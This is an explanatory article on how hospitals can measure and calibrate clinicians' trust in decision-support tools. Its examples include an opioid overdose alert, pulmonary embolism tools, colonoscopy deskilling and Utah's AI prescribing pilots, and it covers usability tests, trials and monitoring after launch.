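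Militello and colleagues also argue that teams can find such misreadings before release. The Florida team found this one by asking physicians both whether they understood the alert and how they would respond to it. The sepsis team could likewise ask doctors what they would do after seeing a "yes". If doctors would start antibiotics without examining the patient, a false alarm will do more harm than the team has assumed, and the screen should put the examination first.

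### What the physicians' trust was worth

Nguyen and colleagues report that physicians expressed trust in the tool, provided that someone had validated the algorithm. "Unless the tool is somehow validated in patients, I wouldn't trust [it]," one said. That condition is sensible, but other physicians gave weaker reasons for trusting the tool. One was impressed that the model used 118 pieces of information, and another felt that more data had to be better. The new version, now live, uses 57. A longer list doesn't make a model more accurate, so the shorter list would not be a good reason for these physicians to trust the new version less.

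A physician in the second round valued the alert because the team had developed it for UF Health's own patients. This is a better reason, since a model can perform worse on patients unlike those in its training data, but it doesn't show how often the alert is wrong.

The researchers asked each of the eight physicians who tried the prototype to recall a recent patient for whom they had ordered an opioid and imagine that the alert had appeared, rather than use the prototype on a real or prepared case. Nobody checked whether the model would have flagged the recalled patients. If only about 1 in 50 patients trigger the alert, most of those recalled probably wouldn't have triggered it, unless the physicians chose unusually risky ones.

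Three of the four physicians in the first round ordered naloxone anyway. They weren't necessarily over-relying on the model, because naloxone can be a reasonable precaution even for a patient the model wouldn't flag. One physician in the early sessions thought everyone on long-term opioids should have it. The orders are therefore weak evidence of whether the physicians believed the risk estimate.

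Nguyen and colleagues found serious problems with the design in their tests. They describe no session with a deliberately wrong alert, so the tests couldn't show whether the physicians' trust was calibrated.

An error planted in a risk estimate has to be one that other information contradicts. A patient not overdosing doesn't make an alert wrong, since the alert predicts that 332 out of 333 won't. For instance, the alert could appear because the record includes another patient's prescriptions, or fail to appear for a patient who gets opioids and sedatives from three other clinics. The physician could find those prescriptions in the state's prescription database, which the model doesn't use. The team added this limitation to the second prototype, so the test would also show whether physicians noticed it and acted on it.

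### The DEMONSTRATE trial

UF Health switched the alert on in 13 primary care clinics on 8 April 2025, in a pilot trial called DEMONSTRATE. The researchers compare patients' care before and after that date. They considered a randomized trial, but the heads of the two departments wanted all the clinics to start together to avoid confusion. The older, rule-based naloxone alert stays on during the trial. If prescribing becomes safer, the cause may be the new alert, the old one, or a general change in how doctors use opioids.

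The main outcome for patients is a weak test. A patient counts as a success if any one of six things is true:

- the patient has access to naloxone;
- there is no record of an overdose or of emergency naloxone treatment;
- the patient has had no emergency visit or hospital stay for an overdose or opioid addiction;
- the patient's opioid prescriptions don't overlap with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives;
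- the daily opioid dose is below a set limit;
- the patient has a referral for pain treatment without drugs.

Only about 1 in 333 flagged patients overdoses in three months, so more than 99% would probably count as successes without any alert, and the combined figure could hardly improve. The researchers also plan to report each part separately, and the change in naloxone access should be much more informative.

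The researchers will count how often physicians order naloxone after an alert and which reasons they give for overriding it. These counts measure acceptance, which the alert's design influences. The alert preselects "Order Naloxone" if the patient has had no naloxone order in the past year, so a physician can order the drug by clicking "Accept" without reading the alert. The researchers will at least identify orders that physicians accept and then delete before signing.

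At least 13 physicians will also complete a questionnaire and an interview. The questionnaire includes the statement that the alert identifies the right patients, but physicians will have little basis for judging this. Hong and colleagues expect each physician to have at least one or two opportunities to use the alert in six months. At four alerts a year, a physician would wait about 83 years, on average, to see an alerted patient overdose within three months. At that rate, feedback about individual patients can't calibrate anyone's trust. Physicians need figures on the model's performance across many patients, which the alert provides through a linked page of questions and answers. But in the earlier tests, physicians said they would open that page only at first or when they had time.

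The trial's results don't appear to be published yet. A copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah, last updated in April 2026, lists 674 participants and an expected completion date of 7 October 2026.

Several of the same researchers are working on a stronger trial at UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 181 primary care practices were randomly assigned to usual care, a passive notice of elevated risk, or the notice plus interrupting prompts. Some prompts suggest naloxone, and others ask for a brief reason when a physician starts an opioid, exceeds a set dose or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine. The Florida team chose an interrupting alert based largely on physicians' opinions, and this trial can test whether interruptions change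 what physicians prescribe. The main analysis covers 798 patients, and results are expected by mid-2027.

Gellad and colleagues will also look at low-risk patients whose clinicians had seen alerts for other patients. This could show whether clinicians become less careful when no alert appears. The trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses, so its main outcome is safer prescribing.

### PE Dx, a tool for diagnosing lung clots

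A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It can kill quickly, but its symptoms have many other causes, and the CT scan used to diagnose it exposes patients to radiation. Emergency physicians can use a risk score to decide whether to order a scan or start with a D-dimer blood test, which can rule out a clot in low-risk patients.

Pascale Carayon's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed PE Dx to help physicians diagnose pulmonary embolism. It fills in parts of the risk score from the patient's record and recommends a next step. It uses fixed clinical rules, not machine learning, so a physician can check its reasoning line by line. In *The Design of PE Dx, a CDS to Support Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis*, Hoonakker, Carayon and colleagues suggest that poor design may explain why clinicians have resisted such tools. The group used human factors methods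 to improve on that design.

*Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support* (Carayon, Hoonakker and colleagues, 2019) compared PE Dx with MDCalc, a website of medical calculators. Thirty-two emergency physicians used both on simulated cases.

| | PE Dx | MDCalc |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions about the next step | 94% | 84% |
| Average time per case | 96 seconds | 117 seconds |
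| Workload | Lower | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Lower |

All four differences were statistically significant. Inappropriate decisions fell from 16% to 6%, and physicians also took less time, so they weren't just being more careful. These results are much better evidence than the overdose alert's usability tests, because the researchers measured decisions and compared the tool with another one.

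The result doesn't show whether physicians would catch a mistake by PE Dx. Filling in the score automatically saves work, but it also removes a step in which the physician would have looked at each item. If the record omits a surgery from last month, for example, the score could be too low. The researchers could test this by removing a few entries or making them outdated, then counting how many the physicians correct.

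PE Dx went live in one emergency department in December 2018. Physicians there agreed that diagnosing embolisms was a major problem and that risk scores could help. HIP's *Usability of a Human Factors-based Clinical Decision Support in the Emergency Department* reports that they rarely used the tool, although they rated its usability highly, as others had in the simulation. It lists poor integration with the physicians' workflow among several barriers. Google's eye-screening system had also had problems with clinic routines in Thailand, despite its high accuracy.

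### An earlier embolism tool

A team in New York had tested a similar tool a few years earlier. The tool also relied on fixed rules and used the Wells score, a well-established set of criteria for estimating the risk of an embolism. For *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2015), Press, McCullagh and colleagues recruited seven emergency medicine residents at a hospital in Queens. Four thought aloud as they worked through written cases. The team then made changes, such as filling in some boxes automatically, and the other three residents tried the tool while treating actors who played patients.

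The residents liked the tool. The first group called it well organized and thought it better than clinical judgment when the diagnosis was unclear. The second group also said it was useful for patients at low or intermediate risk. But the second group disagreed with it in both of their intermediate cases, where they judged the patients to be at high risk and ordered a CT scan when the tool recommended a D-dimer test. They agreed with it in the four other cases, where the risk was clearly high or low.

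Two cases are too few to estimate a rate of under-reliance, but the residents' behavior contrasted with their comments. They followed the tool when it agreed with them and rejected it in the uncertain cases where they had said they wanted it. If Press and colleagues had stopped after the first group, they would have recorded the praise for the tool but missed the disagreement with it.

The residents also disliked both points at which the tool could appear. By the time they ordered a test, they had already made up their minds, and when they first opened the patient's record, they didn't yet have the information to complete the tool. The overdose alert also appears late, but it prompts the physician to add naloxone to a plan, which is easier than giving up the plan.

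The same health system later put a Wells tool into two emergency departments, apparently as a follow-up to these tests. It opened when a clinician ordered a test for an embolism, the later of the two times. Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, report that clinicians who used it ordered 37% fewer unnecessary CT scans, but that only 15% of clinicians used it. If those 15% ordered a typical number of scans, total unnecessary scans would have fallen by less than 6%. Some of the 37% may also be due to differences between clinicians who choose to use such a tool and those who don't.

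Richardson and colleagues surveyed 50 users about their reasons. Forty-five said there were too many alerts, 43 felt annoyed when the tool popped up, 39 thought good doctors didn't need it, and 35 said their colleagues didn't use it. *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support* (Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with 12 clinicians. Some said they already did the scoring in their heads. Others feared the consequences of missing an embolism, or distrusted the Wells score because it leaves out some known risk factors.

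Only some of the reasons clinicians disregard a risk score are problems of trust. If a clinician doubts the score because it omits a risk factor, researchers can check that doubt against patient outcomes. A clinician who fears a lawsuit may trust a low score completely and still order a scan. Clinicians who estimate risk in their heads may be right that they don't need the score, which researchers can test by comparing their estimates with the score's results on the same patients.

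The team redesigned the tool with features meant to influence behavior, such as a message that the health system supports its use. It tested six ideas and kept two, along with a default setting. Physicians rejected an estimate that the tool would take 12 seconds because no length of time seemed short enough. A six-month pilot of the new version began in October 2021.

### What the two embolism tools show about design methods

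| | PE Dx | Wells tool in New York |
|---|---|---|
| People in the simulation or usability tests | 32 physicians | 7 residents |
| Compared with | MDCalc | No other tool |
| Main evidence before launch | Decisions, time, workload and satisfaction | Comments and six acted cases |
| After launch | Rated as highly usable, but little used | Used by 15% of clinicians |

The comparison doesn't show that PE Dx's more thorough design process led to its better results. Only PE Dx was tested against another tool, MDCalc, so nobody knows whether the Wells tool would also have beaten MDCalc. The New York team used human factors methods too, including thinking aloud, simulation and revision. The tools also differed in their hospitals, users and features.

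As with the display for colorectal cancer screening, the comparison with MDCalc doesn't show how much the design methods contributed. Much of the benefit may have come from filling in the score automatically. To test the design process, researchers could give several teams the same clinical rules and budget, have half of them use human factors methods, and compare the resulting tools on the same cases. This would be expensive, and the tools would have to be wrong in some of the cases.

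## Checking trust after the system is in use

A usability test measures how people rely on a system they have known for about an hour. The nurses in the sepsis test had just finished their training, saw the system make four errors across 20 patients, and knew someone was watching. After six months on the ward, they will have seen hundreds of correct answers, perhaps one or two alarming mistakes, and possibly a new version of the software. Their over-reliance could by then be well above or below the 30% measured in the test.

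### How trust changes with experience

People tend to rely on a system more after a run of correct answers and less after mistakes they notice. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the assistant that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, there was no clear trend. Trust started high, and students mostly lost it when they saw errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and build up.

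A good record can also make the next error more dangerous. In one experiment, the last conversation challenged a correct answer that students had been about 95% sure of. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up that answer if the assistant had been right four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. A nurse who has seen the alert get every patient right for a month may be similarly inclined to trust it when it first misses a case.

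Those students had only five short conversations. Longer studies exist, but they often measure what people say about a system. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. The students were surveyed before a class on Copilot, after the class, and again after a 10-day project with it. Average trust rose from each survey to the next, but after the project students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work and do some tasks by hand. They may have learned which tasks to trust it with, but the study deliberately measured trust as an attitude, not how often students accepted bad code. The instructor also gave demonstrations in the class, so experience alone may not explain the first rise.

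*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people's ratings of AI reliability rose over three waves of a survey, and calls this pattern "calibrated trust". Higher ratings could reflect better AI, more experience or growing complacency, and the ratings alone can't show which.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts developed trust in an AI over time, even though they recognized that it was imperfect. Their trust could have been well calibrated, or they could have become used to putting up with errors. The paper also cites experiments with repeated legal decisions, in which trust depended partly on when the errors occurred.

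### A monitoring procedure

The hospital can't assume that its nurses will follow any of these patterns, so it needs its own data. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Log each answer and what happened next.** The log should include the software version, the age of the readings, the refill time the nurse entered, what she did and the patient's later diagnosis. After a "no", the team has to infer her decision from whether she made a call or an extra check.
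2. **Review a random sample of patients, including those with a "no".** Two clinicians who can't see the alert's answer judge from the chart whether each patient was developing sepsis.
3. **Calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each quarter.** The team should separate wrong "yes" answers from wrong "no" answers, and compare day with night, new staff with experienced staff, and different kinds of patients.
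4. **Go back to the ward when a rate shifts.** The numbers can show where reliance has changed, but the team will usually have to watch and interview staff to learn why.
5. **Repeat the test with planted errors after each update.**

The team should agree beforehand what will trigger action, such as over-reliance above the 45% limit it used in the final test. Otherwise, it may be tempted to explain away each small increase. It should also promise not to discipline anyone based on the data, as airlines do when they observe their crews.

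Airports test security staff more directly. Their X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, and managers record whether the operator spots it. A hospital can't safely show a false "no" for a real patient, but it can plant errors in simulated cases during annual training.

### How a steady acceptance rate can hide a problem

Suppose the team reviews 1,000 patients in the first quarter after launch and another 1,000 in the fourth.

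| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alert's accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Right answers followed | 860 of 950 | 820 of 900 |
| Wrong answers followed | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Acceptance | 88% | 88% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 9% | 9% |

A manager who tracked only how often nurses accept the system's answers would see no change, even though nurses now follow three times as many wrong answers. If nurses were still as good at spotting errors as before, they would have accepted fewer answers as accuracy fell.

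Dividing the patients into two groups helps to explain what happened.

| | Wrong answers, first quarter | Of these, followed | Wrong answers, fourth quarter | Of these, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on a beta-blocker | 20 of 100 | 8 (40%) | 80 of 400 | 52 (65%) |
| Other patients | 30 of 900 | 12 (40%) | 20 of 600 | 8 (40%) |

The alert is as accurate as before for each group of patients. Overall accuracy fell because the hospital moved heart patients onto the ward, and many of them take beta-blockers. Over-reliance rose only for patients on beta-blockers, so the team watches nurses care for those patients. It finds that nurses used to press the skin and count, but now they have four times as many patients who need this check and often type "2 seconds" without doing it. A reminder to be careful probably wouldn't help much. The hospital could give the nurses more time or ask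 the developers to add the drug chart to the model.

The team needs a large sample to detect such a change. With 50 wrong answers in one quarter and 100 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, just under the 20-point rise. With 200 patients per quarter, the margin would be about 37 points. But reviewing 1,000 charts at ten minutes each takes a clinician nearly 170 hours. The team could review fewer charts overall by choosing more of those where errors are likely, such as those of patients who later went to intensive care, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the rates.

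### Missing and misleading outcomes

These calculations require knowing who was developing sepsis, which reviewers often can't work out, partly because treatment changes the outcome. Suppose the alert shows "yes" for 150 patients, 100 of whom are developing sepsis. Early antibiotics cure 30 of the 100 before they meet the formal definition. In the records, those 30 look like false alarms, so the alert seems to have been right about 70 patients instead of 100. Nurses who correctly followed the alert for those 30 would appear to have over-relied on it.

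Other distortions make the alert look better than it is. A doctor who sees a "yes" may be more likely to write "sepsis" in the chart, and the diagnosis then seems to confirm the alert. Patients with a "no" may get fewer blood tests, so doctors never discover some of the cases the alert missed.

Reviewers who can't see the alert's answer are less likely to copy it, but the notes they read may already reflect it. The hospital can also run the alert silently on a ward that hasn't started using it, where it can't influence treatment or diagnosis. For some patients, it will still be unclear whether the alert was right. The team should calculate the over-reliance rate twice, counting the alert as right about all of these patients and then as wrong about all of them. If the two results are far apart, the team doesn't yet know the rate.

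Nurses face the same problem when they try to learn from experience. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on advice often comes late, depends on many other factors or never comes at all. A hospital can partly make up for this by sending the ward a few reviewed cases each month, with the alert's output, the nurse's decision and the reviewers' conclusion. The cases should include correct outputs as well as errors, so that nurses don't just become warier.

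### When the model changes

An update can make an alert more accurate and still lead staff to follow more wrong answers. Suppose the old version is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, and nurses follow 20 of those wrong answers. The new version is wrong about only 40. Fifteen of these are errors of a kind the old version also made, and nurses follow 6 of them. The other 25 affect patients for whom the old version was reliable. Nurses have stopped checking the answers for these patients, so they follow 20 of the 25, which raises the total from 20 to 26.

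Before releasing the update, the team should run both versions on the same past patients and list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Those cases are the best source of planted errors for the next test. If nurses catch few of them, the hospital should delay the update or warn staff about the kinds of patients involved.

Hospitals also need to know when a tool has been updated. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it first received. A contract that requires vendors to give notice of every change and allow time to test it would reduce this risk.

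### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy

Long use of an AI may also affect how well people work without it, and therefore how well they can catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after.

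Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the doctors were exposed to AI and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure were 0.69 times the odds before. Scimex quotes a comment published with the study that describes it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

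The study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of centers that carried on without AI. Other changes that winter, such as in staffing, workload or patients' reasons for coming, could have contributed. Patient mix matters because people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The researchers adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* mentions random allocation after the AI arrived. That would make it less likely that doctors kept the easy patients for unassisted examinations, but it doesn't make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones.

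Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced specialists to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a computer highlighting growths. Budzyń and colleagues themselves described a negative effect on doctors' behavior. The distinction matters because a change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

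Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results reassuring. Doctors could plausibly learn from an AI that points out growths they had missed, and also pay less attention when it is off. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centers and track unassisted detection at every center in the study for a year or more.

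A hospital introducing a sepsis alert can have nurses assess a set of simulated patients without it before launch and every six months afterwards. If the nurses get worse at recognizing signs of sepsis such as cold hands and confusion, they will also get worse at noticing when the alert misses a case.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot of an AI that prescribes topical acne treatments. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app from the company Nolla Health, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for Becker's Hospital Review, that physicians oversee the AI in three stages. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it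 goes out, review prescriptions for about the next 500 patients after they go out, and then check only a sample.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final check as a weekly review of a sample, but ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company as saying that physicians would review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

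This is a sensible way to base trust on evidence, because oversight is reduced only after the AI has met a target. Whether 100 patients, or the 600 in the first two stages together, are enough depends on how rare the errors are.

| How often the AI makes a certain error | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 600 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99% |
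| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% |

The first two stages would therefore reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose the AI gives 1 patient in 1,000 a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy, because it misreads an answer. There is a 55% chance that this wouldn't happen to any of the first 600 patients. Even with no errors in 600 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.5%. In the third stage, each wrong prescription has a one in ten chance of being in the company's monthly sample. If there were two in a month, physicians would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one, unless a patient reported a problem.

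The agreement target is also less strict than it sounds. An AI that physicians would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The target treats all disagreements alike, although recommending a slightly weak cream matters much less than missing a skin cancer.

More importantly, a physician's agreement may not mean the AI was right. The physicians presumably see the AI's choice before they approve or reject it, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The company says two physicians review each of the first 100 prescriptions independently of each other, but the same suggestion could sway both. The physicians could instead choose a treatment before seeing the AI's. The company could also add invented patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions and count how many the physicians reject.

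The company told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. It also claimed, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with over 96% of recommendations in real cases. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would almost certainly appear among 10,000, but the company would find it only if someone compared each recommendation with a reliable answer.

An older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, has higher thresholds. Healthesystems reports that physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months, according to TechTarget, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information about the rest. They also judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. Publishing both figures is useful because a company could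 raise the agreement rate just by having its AI refer every difficult case.

Nolla's thresholds may be reasonable for mild acne, since the treatments carry fairly low risk and patients can message a physician. They would be much too low for a drug that could kill 1 patient in 1,000. Even for acne, the final sample could be more useful if physicians reviewed a random selection of typical patients and a larger share of unusual ones, such as those with other skin conditions or unclear photographs. The state may have limited information of its own. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, and KSL reports that the company sends the state monthly figures on patients served and any outcomes it has observed.
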